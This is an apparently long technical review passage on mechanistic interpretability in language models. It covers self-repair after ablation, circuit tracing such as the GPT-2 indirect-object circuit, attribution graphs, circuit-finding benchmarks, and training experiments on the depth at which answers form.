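Skipping a layer changed the contributions of later layers considerably if it was in the first half of the model, but little if it was in the second. The second-half layers still mattered about as much as the first-half ones for the current prediction, so they seem to contribute to the output largely independently of one another.

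In another version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because information can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above the skipped one, but that alone would not produce a sharp drop halfway through.

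The logit lens's predictions began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. This is earlier than the late rise Billa found in Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because Csordás and colleagues measured any movement towards the final probabilities rather than just whether the right answer ranked first. The two models also differ in size.

### Looking for intermediate results

If a model solves a problem by combining intermediate results, later steps should happen in later layers, and longer problems should use more of the network. Csordás and colleagues looked for both patterns.

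The first test replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. This shows how far into the network the model still uses that token. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and those needed for later steps stopped mattering no later than the others. The results were less clear for a question that required two facts, but the second half of the network again contributed little.

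For the second, they computed a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e_l on later tokens:

depth score = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

The score was no higher for harder competition mathematics problems or for questions that required more facts. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the model applies a fixed amount of computation instead of building on intermediate results.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurements support. Biran and colleagues found that both the bridge entity and the final answer appear, on average, in the first half of Llama 3 8B, so weak effects in the second half are not evidence against a two-step chain. The depth score could also miss such a chain. If the second lookup accounts for 2% of the total effect and moves five layers later, the score rises by only 0.1 layers, which would be hard to detect with 20 examples per level.

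The arithmetic test has a different weakness, because a model could copy every number to the last position by the middle of the network and then perform the steps there in order. The original tokens would then all stop mattering at the same depth. Csordás and colleagues report that layers in the second half hardly depend on one another, which makes a long chain there unlikely. Their results are good evidence that harder problems do not push the whole computation into later layers, but a short chain within the first half remains possible.

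### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how later layers compensate for a missing one in a 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct effect on the answer's logit (what its own output adds through W_U) with its total effect (the change when later layers can respond).

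In most layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal also deprives later layers of its output. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 began to contribute much more to the answer. Feed-forward layers that normally lowered the answer's logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suggested as the cause.

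Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text, and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. There are at least three ways to get this number:

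- A later head adds 0.3 more than usual. The removed head did useful work, and the ablation hides most of it.
- A later neuron normally cancels 60% of what the head writes. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the head's net contribution really was 0.2.
- The final normalisation rescales the stream, and no later component responds at all.

The third case needs some arithmetic. Let S be the size by which the normalisation divides the stream before the ablation and S′ the size afterwards. For a head with nothing after it except the normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

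change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

If the original logit is 15 and the ablation shrinks the stream by 2%, so that S/S′ is about 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The shrinkage therefore hides more than half of the head's direct effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation always shrank the stream and resample ablation did so 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough because self-repair varies so much between prompts. Removing a helpful head sometimes improves the prediction.

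Repair also distorts curves that show ablation effects by layer. More later layers can compensate for the removal of a middle layer than for the removal of one near the end. If ablation effects grow towards the output, part of the growth may occur because fewer layers are left to compensate.

### Measuring what repair hides

One response is to measure direct effects instead, since the direct effect in the example is 0.5 regardless of how later components respond. But this measure misses the contribution of a component that only supplies information to others, such as the head in layer 1 of Read that copies the landmark into storage. McGrath and colleagues found many such cases in early layers, which had large total effects when ablated but direct effects close to zero.

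Another is to freeze later components at their normal outputs during the ablation. Freezing all of them, including the normalisation, leaves only the direct effect. Freezing one at a time shows which component does the repairing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) defines the repair due to a head u, after the removal of a set of heads S, as

repair(u) = score with S removed − score with S removed and u frozen

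If removing S lowers the score from 3 to 2, and also freezing u lowers it to 1.2, then u had made up for 0.8 of the loss. Removing u alone might not reveal that it acts as a backup for S.

Rushing and Nanda also argue that repair is a smaller problem for finding important components than for measuring how important they are. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually still rank highest even when their importance is greatly underestimated. This is reasonable on average, but researchers explaining one behaviour usually study a narrow set of prompts, and repair can be complete on such a set.

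*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that compensation is a fixed property of the intact network, which ablation merely exposes. Patrawala and colleagues found an approximately linear response, which is consistent with this. When they removed a layer's contribution completely, the next layer sometimes switched from opposing that contribution to supplying part of it. The *Dose* paper also notes that direct effects become less reliable further from the unembedding, and says this is why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. Compensation in early layers may therefore be common but hard to detect.

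### Removing one direction

Removing a direction may not remove the concept. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested this in BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". They edited the subject's grammatical number at each layer and checked the result with separately trained probes. An edit is *complete* if the probes can no longer tell whether the subject is singular or plural, and *selective* if other information, such as the number of "keys", stays the same.

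For a property with two values, completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability that the probe assigns to "plural". If the probe still assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the removal, completeness is only 0.2. Methods that removed the concept were far less reliable on the two criteria together than methods that replaced one value with the other, and no method was reliable at every layer. The measured effect of removal can therefore vary across layers because the removal works better at some layers than at others, even if the model relies on the concept equally at every layer.

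Before running the analysis, Henry committed to the prediction that if a model builds a concept over a range of layers, removing the concept's direction in the middle of that range would suppress the concept most for the least damage to everything else. To test this, Henry planned to remove the difference-of-means direction at each layer in turn and compare the suppression with the change in the model's output on unrelated prompts.

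The prediction failed. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, suppression was about the same at any layer after the concept had formed, and the damage was lowest in late layers, so the best place to intervene was after the formation zone. Henry calls this *redundant encoding*, but a single copy could produce the same result. A difference written at layer 10 stays in the residual stream until another block cancels it, so removing it at layer 10 or layer 20 can have the same effect on the output. Late removal would do less damage because fewer blocks process the altered vector.

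In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of layer mattered more. Henry attributes this to a sparser encoding but notes that these models are also newer and differ in architecture. The Gemma-2 results are particularly hard to interpret because removing a single direction had an unusually weak effect, although activation patching recovered the concept almost completely. The removal probably missed much of the concept, as expected from Canby and colleagues' results.

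A larger evaluation of 28 models was more favourable to the zones. Removal reduced the separation between the two groups by more than the threshold of 20 percentage points in 98% of even the weakest zones, compared with 28% of layers far from any peak. But Henry also uses this separation to define the zones, which gives them some built-in advantage. A small test on next-token predictions avoids this circularity. In 27 of the 28 models, removing the concept's direction had an effect specific to that direction, but removing it at the peak worked no better than removing it at comparable control layers.

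### Whether the step could happen at another depth

Deleting layers shows that Read needs both layer 1 and layer 4, but not why the answer appears in layer 4. Moving layer 4 explains more, because it shows that layer 4 must come after layer 1 but could come two layers sooner. If layer 4 runs immediately after layer 1, Read still outputs "Rome", because the information layer 4 needs is already in place. If layer 4 runs before layer 1, the answer is lost.

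A similar experiment in Gemma would take the block that makes "Thursday" output-aligned and run it at progressively earlier layers. If the block still worked there, that would show the answer could become output-aligned before layer 19. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a trained block may depend on how vectors are typically arranged at its usual layer.

Self-repair is some evidence that a step can also happen later than usual. On the sentences about John and Mary, the heads that normally copy the right name are in earlier layers than their backups. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads start copying the name when the earlier heads are missing, or when the backups receive the residual stream that the earlier heads normally read. The usual layer may just be the first one with a head that can perform the step.

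Rushing and Nanda connect this with the *iterative inference hypothesis*, which holds that the residual stream contains a guess at the output and that each layer's role is to improve it. If so, many layers can perform the same step, and once one has done it, less remains for later layers to do. Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against a general version of the hypothesis, since some basic heads don't seem to have backups and complex circuits need particular components in a particular order.

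Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same *relative* depth matched best, such as those halfway through each model. The deeper model therefore seems to spread similar work over more layers. If a fixed number of dependent steps determined when a computation happens, we would expect it to finish at a similar layer number in both models. This is a correlation between two models from one family, but it suggests that the depth of a step depends on how training distributes work over the available layers as well as on what the step requires.

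## Tracing the circuit that writes the answer

A circuit is an attempt to describe what a head writes and which earlier components it relies on, whereas ablation can show only that an answer depends on the head. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, define a circuit as the smallest set of components and connections that still performs a task when everything outside it is ablated. Researchers usually start from the output, where they can work out what each component contributed to the answer because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs. They then trace the inputs of those components backwards.

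### Splitting a logit into contributions

The last residual stream vector is the embedding plus the output of every head and feed-forward part. Call these outputs c_1 to c_n:

h_L = h_0 + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n

RMSNorm divides this vector by its size s, the square root of the average squared entry. Let u(t) be the row of W_U for token t, multiplied by RMSNorm's learned factors. Then

logit(t) = u(t)·h_0/s + u(t)·c_1/s + … + u(t)·c_n/s

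Each term is the *direct logit attribution* of one component. The terms sum exactly to the logit if s is the value from the run itself.

For example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers, with u(Mary) = (1, 1) and u(John) = (−1, 1), and a prompt whose correct answer is "Mary". The outputs in the table add up to (7, 1), so s = √((49 + 1)/2) = 5.

| Component | Output | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Difference |
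| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Head in layer 7 | (0, −4) | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Head in layer 9 | (10, 0) | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Head in layer 10 | (−3, 0) | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Feed-forward part of layer 11 | (0, 3) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 1.6 | −1.2 | 2.8 |

The layer 9 head raises the score for "Mary" relative to the other name, and the layer 10 head lowers it. The layer 7 head adds nothing directly to the difference between the two scores, but it may still be essential. If the layer 9 head uses the layer 7 head's output to choose between the names, removing the layer 7 head could reverse the answer.

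These contributions also don't predict the effect of an ablation, because the final normalisation responds to it. Removing the head in layer 10 would raise the difference to 4.0 if s stayed at 5, but s rises to about 7.1 and the difference stays at about 2.8. (In a real model, whose vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, one head usually has a much smaller effect on the size.)

A head's contribution can be split further by the positions it reads from. If the head gives position j an attention weight of α_j and would write the vector w_j if it read only from there, position j contributes α_j · (u(t)·w_j)/s. If w_j is at right angles to u(t), position j contributes nothing, even when the head attends to it strongly.

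### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one of the first detailed circuits in a real language model. It studied GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on the John and Mary task that later patching studies adopted. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

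To find which heads influence which, they introduced path patching. It measures how much a sender head affects a receiver, which can be the output or another head's queries, keys or values. (A head's query and keys determine where it attends, and its values supply what it copies.) The method has four steps:

1. Run the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run a version with three unrelated names, so that no name is repeated, and save the outputs again.
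3. Run the original sentence with the sender's output taken from step 2 and every other head's output held at its value from step 1. Save what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only what the receiver gets, and let everything after it respond.

The fall in the logit difference measures the importance of that route. Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 excludes routes that pass through them. The feed-forward parts are not held fixed, so the measurement includes effects that pass through them.

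### Finding the name to copy

Wang and colleagues started at the output and found the heads that affect it, then the heads that affect those, and so on. The circuit has 26 heads, including eight backups. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from 0.

| Group | Heads | Position in the sentence | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before |
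| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Use that record to attend to "went", and also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | Bring the signal to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
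| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The more the name movers attended to a name, the more they wrote along that name's row of W_U, with a correlation above 0.81. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads mainly indicate a location to avoid, that of the repeated name, though they also carry information about the name itself. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the information about the name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the information about position lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John", and reversing both lowered it to −3.16.

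### Why the name arrives in layer 9

The circuit partly explains why the answer appears at a particular depth. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's own position after the first feed-forward part and calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only there. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover in layer 1 could therefore already have written "Mary" if it had attended to the right position, but the model takes until layer 9 to compute which position that is.

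This resembles the toy network Fetch, in which a late attention head reads the answer from another position. In this circuit, the last position mostly receives information about which name to avoid before it reaches layer 9, and "Mary" arrives later, already aligned with the output. If a logit lens fails at layer 8 on such a prompt, that is not evidence that the last position holds the answer in a different encoding.

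A head can only use the output of heads in earlier layers. A name mover that reads from heads 8.6 and 8.10 must therefore be in layer 9 or later, and an S-inhibition head that reads from induction head 6.9 must be in layer 7 or later.

But these dependencies don't require ten layers. The route through the duplicate-token heads has three steps, which could fit into layers 0 to 2, and the route through the previous-token and induction heads has four, which could fit into layers 0 to 3. So the order of the steps explains why the name movers come last, but it leaves about six of the layers before them unexplained.

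Feed-forward parts might account for some of the remaining layers. Wang and colleagues mostly left these parts out of their analysis. They found that removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later ones together made the model unable to do the task.

### How well the circuit holds up

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average output on sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the full model's value. But a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. So we can't judge which circuit is more complete by how closely each matches the model's overall performance.

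They therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. With random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the name movers, the gap between the two logit differences was small. A search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. Self-repair, where other heads compensate for the removed ones, is part of the difficulty. Removing all three name movers from the model lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

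Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a new failure. If the model finds the answer by avoiding a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, the model scored "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Mentioning John a third time instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the experiment is still useful because the prediction could have failed.

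The sentences came from only 15 templates, which is a more serious limitation. The model may use other heads when people are introduced differently, and the original tests would not detect this. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the comparison prompt partly defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a narrower question than how it produces the right name.

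It is also unclear whether the circuit carries over to larger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected the output, but some of them did not attend to either name.

### Heads whose contribution appears only later

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) applied direct logit attribution to much larger models. Each prompt contains a long text with one relevant sentence, and a question that shares few or no words with that sentence. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write the direction for "Yuki", the person the sentence is about. Earlier methods would miss such a head because they looked for heads that copy the word they attend to.

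Each head's score was how much it added to the answer's logit from the relevant sentence, minus the average it added from an equally long stretch elsewhere. In an example with made-up but typical numbers, the 12 relevant tokens add 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and 12 tokens elsewhere add 0.23. One of the relevant tokens adds 1.3 although its attention weight is only 0.08.

To check the ranking, they disrupted the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing each head's query with an average one, which spread its attention almost evenly. The heads could still write to the residual stream, so this tested whether they needed to read from the right place. The model's score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.401 to zero. Disrupting the top 50 heads from the strongest earlier method lowered it only to 0.292, and disrupting random heads made little difference.

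To check whether removing any heads that raise the answer's logit would lower it, Gema and colleagues disrupted heads that contributed to the answer mainly from outside the relevant sentence. This had almost no effect. Their method wasn't the best for every model. In Gemma-3-27B, disrupting its top 20 heads left a score of 0.369, while disrupting 20 heads chosen in the same way from attention alone left 0.118.

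The highest-scoring groups of heads were in layers 29 to 34 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layers 54 to 62 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. In Gemma-3-12B, they ranged from the first layer to the last. Gema and colleagues warn that a concentration in late layers may partly reflect the score itself, because a late head has fewer components after it that can alter what it writes.

They also warn that a head may look inert because its output becomes aligned with the answer only after a later feed-forward part processes it. In the toy network Read, for example, only the layer 4 feed-forward part turns what the layer 1 head stores into the answer. A tuned lens can't reliably correct for this because a feed-forward part is nonlinear. Path patching would detect the head because it lets feed-forward parts respond.

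Gema and colleagues therefore also patched one head at a time in two of the models. The ten most important heads were again mostly in the upper layers (22 to 35 in Qwen3-8B, and 35 to 45 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B). This supports a late concentration in those models, but only two of the ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B had also been in the top ten by direct contribution. Direct contributions seem to identify the general region better than the particular heads.

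Some heads affect the output through later layers. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They patched a head's output just before the word began and measured the rise in the probability of the word's second token. The model predicts that token one position later, so the patched output can affect the prediction only through attention in a later layer, and its direct logit attribution to that prediction is zero.

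Heads that passed this test were mostly in early to middle layers. Heads that copied the next token were more scattered and more often in late layers. Removing the whole-word heads from Llama 2 7B made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at copying nonsense. Removing the single-token heads had the reverse effect. Models may therefore retrieve a word's meaning several layers before they write its first token.

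Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar order in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readings from the Jacobian lens are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, then become coherent and often include concepts that the model isn't about to write. For example, they included "halfway" and "done" as the model counted to five. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model will write next. Because the lens reads the residual stream, these results help locate the switch but don't identify the components that cause it.

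### Attribution graphs

If feed-forward parts supply the facts, heads are only part of the explanation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made these parts easier to trace by training a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate them. The transcoder is a network of features. Only a few are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

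Replacing the feed-forward parts with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The largest one chose the same top token as the original on only 50% of prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a *local* replacement model, which adds back the difference between the original feed-forward outputs and the transcoder's. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this correction preserves the original outputs.

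They also hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The effect of one feature on another's input is then linear. If feature i has activation a_i, writes the vector w_i and feeds a feature j that reads along r_j, the connection between them has the strength

edge(i → j) = a_i · (w_i · r_j)

Here w_i includes any changes the fixed attention heads make to it as they carry it to j's position. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 1.5, the feature adds 3 to the input of feature j. The *attribution graph* contains these edges, as well as edges from the input tokens and error corrections, and edges to the output logits. An edge to an output logit is the same kind of quantity as direct logit attribution, but for a feature instead of a head.

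*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". The "Texas" features, together with features for naming a capital, activate features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step on this prompt, though it doesn't settle the dispute over longer chains. It also helps explain the delay, since the second lookup depends on the result of the first.

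The graphs leave out a lot. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from the graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The error corrections can carry important information that no feature explains, and holding attention fixed hides why a head attended where it did. On the sentences about John and Mary, a graph could show information flowing from "Mary" to the output, but it would omit the S-inhibition heads' effect on where the name movers attend, which explains much of the delay.

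Graphs may also show fewer sequential steps than the model uses. The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* examined a toy model with a known circuit of several dependent steps. The transcoder could replace this circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output, because an early feature can write directly to every later layer. The usual training penalty on active features can encourage this replacement, since a chain of two features incurs a larger penalty than a single feature that does both jobs.

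The post gives preliminary evidence from real language models that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour. A short path in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model itself took few steps.

According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts such graphs, researchers have since built versions for open models, including Gemma-2-2B with single-layer transcoders. Researchers should therefore be able to trace the features that raise the logit of "Thursday" around layer 19 in Billa's sequences and find out when those features' inputs become available.

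### How circuit methods score

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods for finding circuits. Its tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Each method ranks the model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps a share k of them, replaces the rest with activations from another prompt, and calculates

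f(k) = (LD of the circuit − LD of the empty circuit) / (LD of the full model − LD of the empty circuit)

where LD is the logit difference between the right answer and the other prompt's answer. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. The *circuit–model distance* is the area between the curve f(k) and 1, for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model, so lower is better.

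Patching every connection separately is too slow in large models, so most methods estimate the effect of each patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient, which indicates how sensitive the output is to that activation. *Integrated gradients* improves the estimate by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. The table gives the distance for some of the methods Mueller and colleagues tested.

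| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama | Colours, Llama | Harder science questions, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Similarity between outputs and inputs, without interventions | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Whole components, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
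| Connections, simple gradient | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Connections, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Choosing individual connections works much better than choosing whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections when it adds the component. The method that uses no interventions did worse than choosing connections at random in two of the columns.

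The best scores look almost perfect, but we can learn little from them about small circuits. The area gives equal weight to equal ranges of k, so circuits that contain more than half of the model get half the weight. This explains the score for random connections. If they recover nothing until k = 0.5 and then improve steadily to f = 1, the area is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A method that recovered nothing with 0.5% of the connections and everything with 1% would still score about 0.01. To understand why an answer appears late, we need a circuit small enough to follow step by step, and even a score of 0.01 doesn't guarantee one.

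Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, and measured how highly each method ranked the true connections. The best method scored 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28. They suggest that exact patching, which is slow, may have been run on too few examples, and note that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects.

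Results on the benchmark have improved since then. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and removing components with unstable effects worked particularly well. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking of components directly. At each step, they chose a random circuit size and adjusted the ranking so that the top components preserved the answer. Their method leads the public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

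This ranking uses the area under f(k), where higher is better. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. A method can score this high by leaving out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. Such a circuit helps identify what supports an answer, but it does not accurately describe how the full model produces its weaker preference.

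Arora and colleagues recognise that very high values at some circuit sizes can hide failures at others. They propose another score that counts how often the right answer wins and gives small circuits more weight. On this score, their method beat integrated gradients for some types of component and was close behind for others.

They also found that their ranking differed clearly from those of weaker gradient methods for feed-forward parts, but not for attention heads. The choice of method may therefore affect conclusions about whether attention or feed-forward parts align an answer with the output.

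### What the circuit leaves to training

A circuit found for one prompt family may not explain another. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models and found little overlap, even among tasks that all concern grammar. Billa's five prompt families became output-aligned at different layers of the same model, and each may need its own circuit. But Hanna and colleagues also found that circuits for grammatical tasks performed other grammatical tasks better than reasoning or factual ones, so the grammatical tasks may share some mechanisms.

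Even a complete circuit would describe only the finished model. The name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, but if the whole chain had formed three layers lower, the circuit diagram would be the same apart from the layer numbers. Each head stays in the same layer throughout training, so the depth of a step depends on which heads learn to perform it.

Feucht and colleagues found some evidence of how heads acquire their functions. In snapshots saved during OLMo-2-7B's training, some heads that ended up copying whole words had earlier been good at copying single tokens. If heads often change function in this way, a step may end up in a layer because a suitable head was already there. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, however, and observing one training run can't show what would have happened under other conditions. To find that out, researchers have to train models that differ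 in one chosen respect and compare the layers where the same steps end up.

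## Changing the architecture or the training

Retraining is the most direct way to find out what sets the depth of a step, because researchers can change a supposed cause and see whether the emergence layer, E, moves:

effect of the change = average E with the change − average E without it

Both averages should cover several training runs, because two runs that differ only in their random seed may also differ in E.

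Training a large model many times is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small ones. Some studies retrain models but don't measure E afterwards, or measure something that only resembles it.

### Why attention writes away from the output directions

According to Mark Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, attention avoids blurring predictions by keeping away from the output directions. The toy model with "are" and "is" can illustrate this blurring. Suppose x is −1 at the current position, which favours "is", and 4 at an earlier position, where the model predicted "are". A head that weights the two positions equally and copies x writes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Adding this to the current position gives 0.5, so a prediction about a different word has switched the current prediction to "are". If the positions hold the same numbers in y instead, the head leaves x at −1.

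To test this, Oskin trained nine models that differed only in their seed, each with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, like GPT-2 Small, and used the five that trained successfully. After training, Oskin rotated the value vectors of every head 10 degrees towards the output directions and let attention mix them as usual. This raised the prediction loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The ratio was 84 at 20 degrees but fell to 16 at 40 degrees, because a rotation that large does serious harm in any direction.

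When each position kept its own rotated value instead of receiving an average, the ratios at 10 and 20 degrees were only 1.05 and 1.14. Oskin concludes that the extra damage comes entirely from mixing. Whether this follows depends on the baseline used to measure damage, because a model whose attention no longer moves information between positions already predicts badly. If damage was measured against the intact model, the loss of mixing would account for most of it in both conditions and push the ratio towards 1. Comparing the rotated models with unrotated ones that also lack mixing would avoid this problem.

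The angles are weaker evidence than the rotations. Attention's outputs were 75 to 96 degrees from the final logits at every layer, but unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to 90 degrees apart. Feed-forward parts don't mix positions, so they have no blur to avoid, but their outputs in layers 1 to 7 were about as far from the final logits (84.5 degrees on average, compared with 84.9 for attention). Oskin attributes this to feed-forward parts reading from and adding to the same directions that attention uses.

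The feed-forward outputs turned towards the final logits only in the last four layers, reaching an angle of about 55 degrees. On average, the logit lens settled on the final prediction at layer 9.2, and for 39% of tokens it did so only at the last layer. Between layers 8 and 11, the stream vector's length also grew by a factor of 1.74. Rotation preserves length, so this is further evidence that the network adds the answer to the stream instead of rotating existing content into alignment with the output.

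Direct logit attribution traced almost all of the answer to the last few feed-forward layers and almost none to attention. In GPT-2 Small, however, attention heads write the answer for the sentences about John and Mary. An average over ordinary text can therefore hide prompts on which attention heads contribute most of the answer.

### Training every layer to point at the answer

The rotations show that a finished model relies on keeping attention's values away from the output directions. To find out whether a model could learn to work without this arrangement, Oskin trained new models with a penalty for every layer whose logit lens reading differed from the final prediction:

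loss = usual prediction loss + (α/12) · Σ_l KL(final probabilities ‖ logit lens at layer l)

Raising α from 0.1 to 10 brought the stream in the middle layers closer to the final logits. The angle between them was 75 degrees without the penalty and 15 degrees with the strongest penalty. Quality fell steadily as α increased. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped from 0.271 to 0.142. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 19 to 28.

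A second penalty used only the angle between each layer's logits and the final logits. It reduced the angle to about 13 degrees with almost no loss of quality, but the feed-forward and attention parts of the models then made large contributions to the answer's score that mostly cancelled. On average, the feed-forward parts added 9,103 and attention subtracted 8,113. In ordinary models, the feed-forward parts added 255 and attention contributed almost nothing.

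Oskin interprets the opposing contributions as attention cancelling the blur it would otherwise cause. They could also come from the penalty, which constrains the stream's direction but not its length. The final normalisation also discards length, so the penalty does not discourage a model from writing very large vectors and then subtracting most of what it wrote.

A small angle also doesn't mean that a layer has the right answer. Suppose the final logits have one part that is the same on every prompt, reflecting how common each token is, and another part that is specific to the prompt, at right angles to the first and 0.23 times as long. A layer that wrote only the common part would be 13 degrees from the final logits without holding any information about the answer. The KL penalty is harder to satisfy this way because it compares probabilities, which may be why it did more damage.

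A further experiment suggests that the angle can vary independently of the answer. Oskin used the angle penalty to hold the first six layers at 90 degrees to the final logits and the last six at 0 degrees. Most of these runs failed, but training became much more reliable when Oskin also inserted a fixed rotation of the stream between the two halves. A "dense" version of the rotation mixes all the dimensions, and a "sparse" version only swaps neighbouring ones and changes signs.

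| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 |
| 0 degrees at every layer | 6 of 15 | 0.258 | 19.5 |
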